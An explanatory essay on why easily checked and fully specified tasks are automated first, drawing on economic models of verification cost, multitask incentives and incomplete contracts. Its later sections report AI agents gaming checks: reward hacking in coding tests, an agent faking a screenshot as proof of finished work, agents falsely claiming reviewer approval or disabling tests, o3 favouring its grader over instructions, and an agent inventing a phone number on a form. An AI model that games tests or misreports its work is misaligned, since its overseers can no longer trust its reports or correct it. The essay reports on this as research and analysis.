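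Developers can avoid the delay in training by using questions about past events, whose answers are already known. For example, they can give a model the news up to March of one year and ask it to forecast events in June of that year. The model's pretraining data must not include information about those events, or it would be recalling the answers instead of forecasting them. Forecasts can then be graded quickly in training, but a buyer who asks about next year still has to wait to find out whether the forecast was right.

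In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees that AI has caught up. It says language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also says Metaculus's professionals win by a large margin, but they did not in the two 2026 seasons. Its better point is that the tournament questions are all short-term. A question about 2036 takes ten years to score, and there are far fewer past questions with such a long horizon to train on.

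Some forecasts also cannot be fully scored. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander, who writes a blog about science and forecasting, lists conditional questions as an open challenge, such as how a Democratic victory at the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody learns whether a crash would have followed a victory. If they win, people see whether a crash follows but not whether it would have happened anyway. Most business decisions depend on such forecasts, including the imaginary firm's choice of its next product.

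### Easy and hard tasks across the economy

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu drew a similar distinction between tasks that are easy and hard for AI to learn. According to a summary by the business school MIT Sloan, an action in an easy-to-learn task leads directly to an outcome, and success is easy to measure. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn because a cough has many possible causes, and a patient who recovers might have done so without the treatment. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by only 0.7% in total over ten years, and thought even that was optimistic. Early uses of generative AI were mostly easy tasks, and he expected smaller gains on the hard ones, at least at first.

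Some hard tasks can become easier for AI to learn when their outcomes are recorded. If a hospital tracks what happened to each patient who came in with a cough, a developer can train a model on those cases, even though a doctor seeing a new patient doesn't yet know the outcome. Forecasters can use past elections in the same way.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried to measure how suitable every occupation is for reinforcement learning. They had a language model score each O*NET task from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how someone could verify the result, how often feedback arrives and how cheaply a computer could simulate the setting. The 44% of tasks that need a body got zero. They then averaged the scores and converted the result to a 0–100 scale. Data entry keyers scored highest at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Computing and mathematical occupations averaged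 56, office and administrative work 53, and construction 8.

Verification was one of the two lowest-scoring features, while one of the highest-scoring was whether a task leaves something a person can inspect. Much office work therefore produces documents that anyone can read but few people can judge quickly. The ranking also differs from older ones based on what language models can already do. Power plant operators and railway conductors write little, but they score high in the new ranking because their work has clear outcomes and a computer can simulate it. Chief executives and musicians score lower than they did on the older measures.

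Averaging the eight features can hide a low score on an important one. A task that scored 8 on seven features and 1 on verification would still get 68 out of 100, nearly as high as the occupations at the top of the list. If verifier's law is right, that task should be among the hardest to train AI to do. Two other language models produced very similar rankings, but models trained on much the same text may share mistakes about jobs.

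### What it costs to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the buyer's problem. They compare what it costs a machine to do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. In the simplest version of the model:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is the difficulty of the task for a machine, from 0 to 1, and K combines computing power with the stock of knowledge that AI can use. In the second formula, w is a worker's pay, t is how long it takes for the real outcome to become clear, and S is the checker's experience. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail. A longer delay raises the cost of checking even if the checker spends only an hour on the task, because someone has to answer for the outcome until it is known. Experience lowers the cost because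 an expert can often predict the outcome early.

A firm will automate a task if doing so costs less than employing a person. It can afford to verify the result if the check costs less than its budget for verification. These two limits divide work into four zones. Work in the safe industrial zone is cheap to automate and affordable to verify. Work in the runaway risk zone is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Work in the human artisan zone is affordable to verify but too expensive to automate, and work in the pure tacit zone is too expensive to automate or verify.

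The next table uses invented numbers to place four of the imaginary firm's tasks in these zones. Costs are for the amount of work a person does in one hour. The value of w is $40, B is $20, and S is 10, with time measured in days. At these values, the firm can afford to verify any task whose outcome is clear within five days.

| Task | Cost to automate | Time until outcome is clear | Cost to verify | Zone |
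|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices to orders | $1 | 1 day | $4 | Safe industrial |
| Choosing the next product | $5 | 500 days | $2,000 | Runaway risk |
| Installing a check-in screen at a clinic | $300 | 1 day | $4 | Human artisan |
| Coaching a new manager in person | $200 | 1,000 days | $4,000 | Pure tacit |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the table both shares are 50%, so the gap is zero. The firm is still at risk, because it could hand its product choice to AI and not learn for 500 days whether that was a mistake. The gap doesn't reflect this risk because the product choice, which is cheap to automate, is offset by the check-in screen, which people can afford to verify but only a person can install. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the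 danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which make up a quarter of the tasks here.

Now suppose that automation becomes ten times cheaper. Installing the screen costs $30 and coaching costs $20, so all four tasks are cheaper to automate than to give to a person. The cost of verifying them has not changed. The gap is now 50 percentage points, and coaching has moved into the runaway risk zone with the product choice.

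Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen in the real economy too. They argue that computing power keeps growing while human experience does not, and may even shrink. People become good at checking work by doing that work themselves, and AI is taking over the tasks on which beginners learn. If its checkers had half as much experience, the firm could afford to verify only tasks whose outcomes are clear within two and a half days. Murray cites research in which employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in AI-exposed roles. That is consistent with the argument, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

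The widening gap follows largely from the assumptions. In the first formula, enough computing power makes every task cheap to automate, while no term in the second formula falls as computing power grows. Better records and monitoring could shorten the wait for an outcome, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in both. The second formula also leaves out the work of checking. The facts in an essay are already known, so the delay is nearly zero, but someone still has to spend hours looking them up.

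The budget for checking depends partly on who pays for mistakes. A hospital that is liable for a wrong diagnosis will spend more on checking than a website that publishes horoscopes. Hiring better experts doesn't always lower the cost, because their pay can rise faster than their speed. In the example, a more experienced checker who works twice as fast for three times the pay would cost $6 per invoice instead of $4.

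Firms may want AI to do the checking, because the cost would then fall with the price of computing. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one system makes an error in 10% of its outputs. If a second system's blind spots are unrelated to the causes of those errors and it misses one in ten, 1% of all outputs contain an undetected error. If the second system learned from the same material and misses six in ten, 6% do. The two cases look much the same to the firm, since it sees only the errors that the second system catches.

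### Whether checking is easier than producing

Verifier's law is most useful if checking is usually much easier than doing the work. In computer science, that intuition comes from problems like sudoku. It is still unknown whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which is the P versus NP question. Most researchers expect the answer to be no.

The sudoku has only one solution, but when a task has many, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing gets easier as the share of correct answers grows, because the producer needs only one of them. The checker may have to judge a borderline case. For example, it is easy to draw two different networks of dots and lines by giving one of them more lines. But it can be very hard to tell whether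 two tangled networks with the same number of lines are the same network with the dots moved around. Checking can still be easy when there are many correct answers. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and the last digit is enough to recognise one.

In everyday work, checkers often avoid judging borderline cases by sending them back. If a firm asks a programmer for a simple repair and gets 2,000 lines of code that nobody can follow, it can reject the code and ask for something clearer. The checker then only needs to recognise answers that are plainly good.

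Refusing unclear work is a weaker defence against a producer who tries to fool the checker, because that producer will make bad work look clearly good. Someone who wants to steal patient records needs only one harmful line in a firm's software, while a reviewer has to examine every line. Bad work can also pass without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards whatever passes a check will also reward faults the check cannot detect.

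A second AI system can help by searching for faults, since a reviewer can usually confirm a fault quickly once the system has pointed to the line. But if the search finds nothing, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the software is safe. Past experience is also a poor guide, because people know only about the hidden faults that someone eventually found.

The producer can also supply evidence with the work, which speeds up checking when the evidence is hard to fake. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but proving that the result is a product of exactly two primes is hard for anyone who has only the result. If the producer also hands over the two primes, the check is quick. Similarly, the firm's clerk can ask for a delivery note with each invoice, and an editor can ask for a source for each statement in an essay.

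Experiments with language models mostly suggest that checking work is easier than producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then check their own steps, while human experts judged both. On nearly all the problems, a model's verdicts were right more often than the steps it had written. However, a model can match the accuracy of its steps without any skill at checking. If 60% of its steps are correct and it approves every step, 60% of its verdicts are correct too. Its verdicts have to be much more accurate than that for a buyer to rely on them.

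Results in mathematics may also be weak evidence about other work. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates several gaps between judging an answer and producing one that researchers have lumped together. Recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it because of how memory works, while checking a sudoku is easier than solving it because solving requires search. Models can also rate a stronger model's writing above their own without being able to write as well, although nobody can measure good writing objectively.

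*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that the gap in difficulty between producing something and judging it is especially wide in creative work, because a writer has to find something good and new, while a reader only has to recognise it. It also notes that the reader's verdict is approximate. If a publisher always picks the best of twenty AI-written stories, the average quality of what it prints will go up, but any one story may still not be good.

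### Preparing the check in advance

People can often make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of tests for a programming problem. Reading someone else's code is slow, but running good tests on it takes seconds. If the tests take ten hours to write and reading one attempted fix takes half an hour, the tests save time after 20 attempts. A developer who plans to collect thousands of attempts will therefore write the tests, but a firm that wants a single fix may find it faster to read the code.

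Developers can also build problems backwards from their answers. In *RLVE* (2025), a program makes a sudoku by filling in a complete valid grid and then hiding some of the numbers. The program can check any answer against the rules, so nobody has to write a sudoku solver. The same method works for integrals, which are hard to calculate, because the reverse operation, differentiation, is easy. The program might differentiate x² sin x to get 2x sin x + x² cos x and give the model the result to integrate. It then only has to compare the model's answer with x² sin x.

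Office tasks take more preparation. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes training tasks in which an AI operates ordinary computer programs. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a checker. Writing these by hand takes a lot of work because all three must agree, so the project generates them automatically and requires the checker to give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a correctly finished one.

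That rule catches broken checkers but can miss ones that test too little. Suppose the instruction is to move all of March's invoices into a folder. A checker that only looks for at least one file in the folder would satisfy the rule, giving 0 at the start and 1 at the end, but it would also accept an AI that moved a single invoice. *UI-Mate* adds a stage that tests whether each checker matches its instruction. Keles doubts this kind of problem ever goes away completely, because two people asked to test the same system would write different tests.

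Nobody knows whether the bison and broccoli diet is healthy, so nobody can write an answer key for it. Researchers could measure people's cholesterol after eight weeks on it, which is quick and fairly cheap, but a diet that lowers cholesterol can still do harm that takes years to appear.

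## Specification difficulty: whether the goal can be stated fully

Cholesterol is a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal and can come apart from it. People use proxies when the real goal takes too long to check, as with the diet. They also use them when they can't put the real goal into words, which is the problem of specification difficulty. It is separate from measurability, as four tasks show:

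| | Quick to check | Slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to state fully** | Prove a named theorem | Show that a diet lengthens life |
| **Hard to state fully** | Raise a website's clicks | Choose a good company strategy |

Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one sentence: no three positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A computer can check a formal proof of it. The wording still needs care, because without "positive" the statement is false (0³ + 1³ = 1³). It is also easy to state the claim that people who follow a particular diet live longer on average than similar people who don't, but testing it would take decades.

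A website's owner can count clicks within seconds, but wants them only because they usually come from readers who found something useful. A misleading headline gets clicks even when the article isn't useful. To state the full goal, the owner would have to define "useful" for every kind of reader. Success in company strategy, such as choosing the next product, is hard both to measure and to specify.

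Faster checking would help with the diet but not with the clicks, because a system that could test a thousand headlines an hour instead of ten would just find the misleading ones sooner.

### What a bonus does to unmeasured work

Employers had trouble specifying work long before AI. Many pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for that. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation. Most jobs combine duties that are easy to measure with others that are not. A bonus for the measured duty makes people work harder at it, but also draws their attention away from the rest.

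Suppose a support worker at the imaginary firm has ten hours to divide between closing clinics' support requests, which the firm's software counts, and finding out what caused each problem, which nobody can count. The work is worth 20 × (hours closing) × (hours diagnosing) dollars to the firm, so neither duty is worth anything without the other. Five hours on each yields $500, eight hours closing and two diagnosing yields $320, and ten hours closing yields nothing.

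In the model, people will work up to some limit without extra pay and don't mind how they divide the time. Here the limit is ten hours. On a fixed wage, the worker will therefore split the hours evenly if the manager asks. If the firm adds a bonus of $2 for each hour's worth of closed requests, the worker spends all ten hours closing requests, because diagnosis is just as tiring and earns no bonus. The firm then pays $20 in bonuses for work worth nothing. A bonus of one cent would have the same effect on the worker's hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus in this situation is zero.

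The result is this extreme because the hours are perfectly interchangeable and the unmeasured duty is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. For a worker who is indifferent to risk and still does some of both duties, it reduces to:

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

Another hour on the measured duty is worth B₁ to the firm, and another hour on the unmeasured duty is worth B₂. The worker takes d hours from the unmeasured duty for each hour added to the measured one. If B₁ is $30 and B₂ is $50, the best bonus is $30 an hour when d is zero, $10 when d is 0.4, and nothing when d is 0.6. If doing one duty makes the other easier, d is negative and the bonus should be more than $30.

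Some real contracts fit the theory. Commercial construction contracts often reward builders for finishing on time, while home renovation contracts rarely do, although delays are common and very disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a bonus for speed is less likely to harm it. They acknowledge that the reason could instead be that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would make a deadline lapse.

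The theory also implies that a firm should put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and give the remaining tasks to someone else. A firm could divide work between AI and people in the same way. This is practical for matching invoices and phoning suppliers, which are separate tasks. It would not help with the support requests, because nobody can close a request properly without diagnosing the problem.

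### Why instructions leave gaps

The firm could try writing the unmeasured duty into the worker's contract, but "diagnose each fault carefully" leaves open what counts as careful. Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each side must do in every possible circumstance, which real contracts almost never do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

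People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything and because drafting takes time. They also leave out conditions that no court could verify. Some gaps are deliberate, since both sides expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI developers writing a reward face much the same obstacles as lawyers writing a contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. A more careful reward would have prevented that failure. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argue that developers will always miss something, so they should plan for incomplete rewards, much as lawyers plan for incomplete contracts.

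Its central example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not cover vases. A worker with an equally incomplete contract would walk around it, because the employer might charge for the damage, other people would disapprove, and the worker would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms, and courts and customs supply them.

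Adding "don't break vases" to the reward would not be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, most people would accept breaking the vase, unless perhaps it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs some way to consult the norms around it, as the worker does.

They also apply the multitask result to AI. It is easy to reward a driverless car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge, so developers may get better driving by weakening the reward for speed. Developers can also reward a system for broader results. A program that labels photographs on a social network could also earn rewards for the network's growth and lose them for bad publicity. This makes the goal easier to specify because the rewards capture more of what the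 company wants, but harder to measure because the results arrive later and have many other causes.

### Christiano's claim about measurable goals

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, makes a similar argument about society as a whole. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which advice was good. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

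Measurable goals have always been easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because computers can try far more strategies than people. In a later discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano added that organisations with easily measured goals tend to outcompete others. At the imaginary firm, AI would become good at persuading clinics to renew their subscriptions well before it became good at working out what clinics need, and rivals that cared only about renewals would grow faster.

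This argument relies on examples and gives no data on how fast the gap is growing. People can also improve their proxies. For instance, governments survey households about crime partly because victims don't report all of it. In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman objected that people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to make AI even more trustworthy and to reverse problems such as news feeds that maximise clicks. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

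### Reward hacking in tests and in ordinary work

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy without achieving the goal, as the boat did. With language models, researchers have mostly studied it in programming, where the proxy is usually a set of automatic tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review of the evidence written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes results from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR varied the instructions and counted how often the model reward hacked.

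| Instruction added | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The small differences may be due to chance, but a fuller statement of the goal clearly did not solve the problem. Reward hacking is also easy to undercount because some attempts fail. On some tasks, METR first read only the runs with suspiciously high scores, then found many more cases when it read the rest.

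Other tests give very different rates. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Cheating seems to be much more common on harder tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. In one case, an agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was finished. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested tried to obtain answers instead of deriving them, mostly on the hardest problems.

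Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

What counts as cheating depends on what the tester wanted. Rogero cites a June 2026 review by the coding company Cursor, in which an AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful bug fixes on one benchmark. Retrieving solutions invalidates a test of whether the model can work out a fix itself, but a firm with a broken program might be happy with a fix that somebody had already published.

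Faults that the tests miss are a problem for the firm too. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. All the leading agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but they did worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, although honest mistakes in combining features would also produce one. Either way, the visible tests did not fully state what users needed. (Software maintainers also reject some code that passes its tests.)

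In ordinary use, the serious cases are less common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), by the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by claiming that a reviewer had approved the work. Agents also seriously weakened monitoring or review in about 2% of sessions, for example by disabling tests. Some of the sessions were Transluce's own, so the sample may not be typical. But if 2% of sessions involved serious misrepresentation, a firm that ran 50 sessions a day would get about one seriously false report of success a day.

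Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, while *SpecBench* found the opposite. Developers can reduce reward hacking by making tests harder to exploit, but on hard tasks a more capable model may find exploits the developers did not foresee.

### An agent publishes a phone app

Most evidence about what AI can do comes from benchmarks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour precisely specified tasks. A task precise enough for automatic scoring is also precise enough to train on, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Benchmarks can also underestimate AI, for example when a capable agent fails because a CAPTCHA blocks it from a website.

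Kapoor and colleagues propose adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks in realistic conditions. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the record of its actions instead of relying on a score. Earlier examples include the C compiler and a small shop that AI managed.

For their own first test, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to publish an iPhone app in Apple's App Store. They chose a simple app because they were more interested in the paperwork. In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' safeguards or a software crash. The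 fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

Apple's approval was a weak check on quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and one of its store screenshots has obvious formatting errors. The agent also invented a phone number for the review form, although it had asked for help with the login details. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number. If so, this is a small example of the multitask problem, because they counted requests for help but not false entries on forms.

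Without being asked, the agent also reorganised how it checked for a reply during the long wait, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A single run isn't enough to estimate how often an agent would succeed, or how often it would invent a phone number.

### Inferring what people meant

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote before language models were in wide use. Models have since learned a great deal from pretraining about how people treat things like vases. Many people therefore argue that a goal no longer needs to be stated fully, because a capable model will infer the rest and ask when it is unsure.

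Models can turn a request of a sentence or two, which leaves almost everything unstated, into a usable letter or program. There is also some evidence that they are improving in real work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected, rejected or overrode the agent. The rate of these problems fell over time, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of those that remained. Agents can break even clearly stated constraints, such as when a developer writes "don't change the database" and the agent changes it.

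METR's experiment with instructions also suggests that understanding is not the main obstacle, since the model kept reward hacking when the instructions ruled it out. Training may be part of the reason. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tested what OpenAI's o3 did when people's instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. A model can apparently learn to put a score ahead of an intention it understands.

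The evidence that models ask when unsure is weaker. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, by which time a wrong guess could have wasted much of what they had done. All three models are now out of date, so newer ones may do better.

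How often a model asks clarifying questions also depends on the software around it. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested five models on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous information, using four different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Over 20,160 runs, the rate of questions varied more between harnesses than between models. A firm may therefore be able to make a model ask more questions by changing the harness, without waiting for a better model.

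People can also specify a goal gradually, by reacting to drafts, much as two firms can leave a contract open and renegotiate it later. The imaginary firm's owner may be unable to describe a good website but can look at one and say that it is too cluttered. Cheap drafts make this practical, but the owner has to keep looking at them, so AI augments the work instead of automating it.

A model cannot infer a goal, or learn it by asking questions, if the people involved have not agreed on one. If one of the firm's owners wants to sell the company in three years and the other wants to leave it to their children, a model can point out the conflict, but the owners still have to decide what the strategy is for.

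## The argument that checkable tasks are automated first

A common argument is that AI will take over work like matching invoices long before work like setting a strategy, because a computer can grade an invoice match but not a strategy. Verifier's law is a short version of it. The full argument has five premises:

1. Recent gains in AI ability come mainly from reinforcement learning.
2. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can grade the attempts.
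3. The skill that a model gains this way carries over only partly to work that a computer can't grade.
4. Developers build training environments for tasks where this is cheap and the result is valuable.
5. Once a system can do a task cheaply, firms hand the task over to it.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, if training on bug fixes made a model equally good at strategy, it wouldn't matter that a computer can't grade strategies. If firms kept their clerks no matter what AI could do, people would still do checkable work.

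### Where the gains came from

The timing of recent progress suggests that reinforcement learning sped it up. The length of the software tasks that models can finish roughly tripled each year until 2024 and has grown about tenfold each year since, as developers have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. But developers have also improved pretraining and the tools their models use, so the timing alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

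Another clue is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. The tasks it finishes 80% of the time will then be about a third as long as those it finishes half the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fit this pattern. Since GPT-4, the ratio for leading models has been about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04. If a system like GPT-3, a newer model and a person each finished 80% of one-hour tasks, the first would finish half of three-hour tasks, the newer model half of five-hour tasks, and the person half of 25-hour tasks.

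Mineault and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from the increase in post-training that began with GPT-4. That training included reinforcement learning, but much of the reward then came from people's ratings, so the improvement is weak evidence for automatic grading. The ratio has barely changed since GPT-4, although the length of task that models finish half the time has grown 240-fold. Newer models make fewer mistakes at each step but apparently are not much better at recovering from them.

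Freelance writing is the main counterexample to the premise. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied about 1.4 million job posts on a freelancing platform from 2021 to 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts for writing and coding work had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that ChatGPT was less able to do. Posts for writing fell most, by about 30%. Software can't check whether a product description is persuasive, and ChatGPT's developers had mostly relied on pretraining and people's ratings to train it. ChatGPT could therefore replace some paid writing before anyone had a good way to grade writing automatically.

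The study shows that automation can start with work that is hard to grade, though it doesn't directly contradict the premise, which is about gains since then. Writing is still easy to check in use, since a client can read a 200-word product description in a minute. The result counts against the view that a computer must be able to grade the work, but it fits the view that a buyer must be able to check it. Fewer posts don't prove full automation, because many clients may have written the text themselves with the chatbot's help.

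### Grading with a rubric

Automatic grading matters because reinforcement learning uses so many scores. A training run that collects sixteen attempts at each of 5,000 questions needs 80,000 scores. If an expert spent ten minutes on each, the grading would take about seven years of full-time work.

Rubric grading can provide those scores for open-ended work. A developer writes a list of criteria, and another AI model usually judges whether each attempt meets them. Suppose the imaginary firm wants a letter telling clinics about a price rise. The rubric might give three points for stating the new price, three for the date it starts, two for explaining how to cancel, one for staying under 200 words and one for a polite tone. A letter that is too long and doesn't explain how to cancel would get seven out of ten. Judging whether a letter states the date is much easier than judging whether it is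 good, and the points also let the training program rank two imperfect letters.

Rubrics do improve training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used them to train models on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, models trained with the paper's best method scored up to about 30% higher than models trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, written by doctors, so the result is good evidence that models can learn to satisfy a rubric and weaker evidence that their advice would make patients healthier.

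Philosophy is a harder test because it has no agreed set of correct answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, start from the idea that people can often agree on whether an argument is good without agreeing on its conclusion. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics and voting systems. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several questions, including how central the point it attacked was to the text, how well it attacked that point and whether its claims were correct.

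In one text, the author claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes. According to another critique, the second premise hides the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated that critique between 0.95 and 1.

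The experts' agreement suggests that people can grade at least some philosophical arguments reliably. But Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, accepted the bad critique and scored its strength at 0.9. If a developer used a judge like that in training, the model being trained would learn to write bad critiques that sound plausible. Rubrics let computers grade more kinds of work, but the judge still has to be good enough to apply them.

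### METR's tests of judgment

The argument depends most on how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, and the evidence on this is limited. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI agents finishing software projects that would take experts days or weeks and whose progress was easy to verify, such as recreating existing programs and finding security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating opponents. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from AI companies, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single test.

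In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from AI research tasks that require judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently meet METR's bar and still not be worth using. The models' poor result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many human researchers' designs the same staff would find useful.

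In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which METR (2026) had used as one of five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 in September. One of the dataset's scoring methods compares how a model and an expert rank critiques of the same text. A model that puts two critiques in the wrong order gets a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's ratings, so the penalty is 0.95 if the expert rated them 1 and 0.05, but only 0.05 if the expert rated them 0.35 and 0.3.

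A model's score on the dataset depends heavily on agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The next most active rater did 211. AI-written critiques in the dataset are also disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could raise its score by recognising the style, which makes a high score less informative than a low one.

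Cooper and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence on how far skill carries over. Models that were more capable in general were also better at judging arguments. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help, although long reasoning had greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. One would expect this if training on gradable problems taught reasoning that transfers poorly. The experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may benefit more from reasoning.

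OpenAI reported a similar gap the same week. Its models did less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier and more verifiable. Because the tasks also differed in difficulty, the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to verifiability. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Grading these tasks is slow and disputed, which makes it hard to train models on them and to measure progress.

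Mineault and colleagues argue for a rival explanation of the pattern, that AI progresses where both training data and ways of measuring success are plentiful. People write down their conclusions much more often than how they noticed a mistake or decided to change their approach, so models have few examples of those skills. The researchers asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web app for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but often included positions that break the rules of chess.

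A computer can check a chess position instantly, and the app had already loaded software that could do it, but the model didn't use it. An available check therefore isn't enough, because the model also has to recognise when to run it. If missing data is the main problem, better rubrics won't solve it. Mineault and colleagues recommend training on other kinds of data, such as recordings of people thinking aloud as they work.

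### Which tasks developers choose to train on

Developers are looking for ways to train AI on ordinary work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite reports that OpenAI expects AI systems to learn from recordings of how professionals handle their daily work, and that Meta has begun recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens. These recordings capture what people did but not whether it was right, so developers can use them to train AI by imitation even where they have no way to grade the result. Developers are therefore investing in some work that, according to the argument, they would leave until later.

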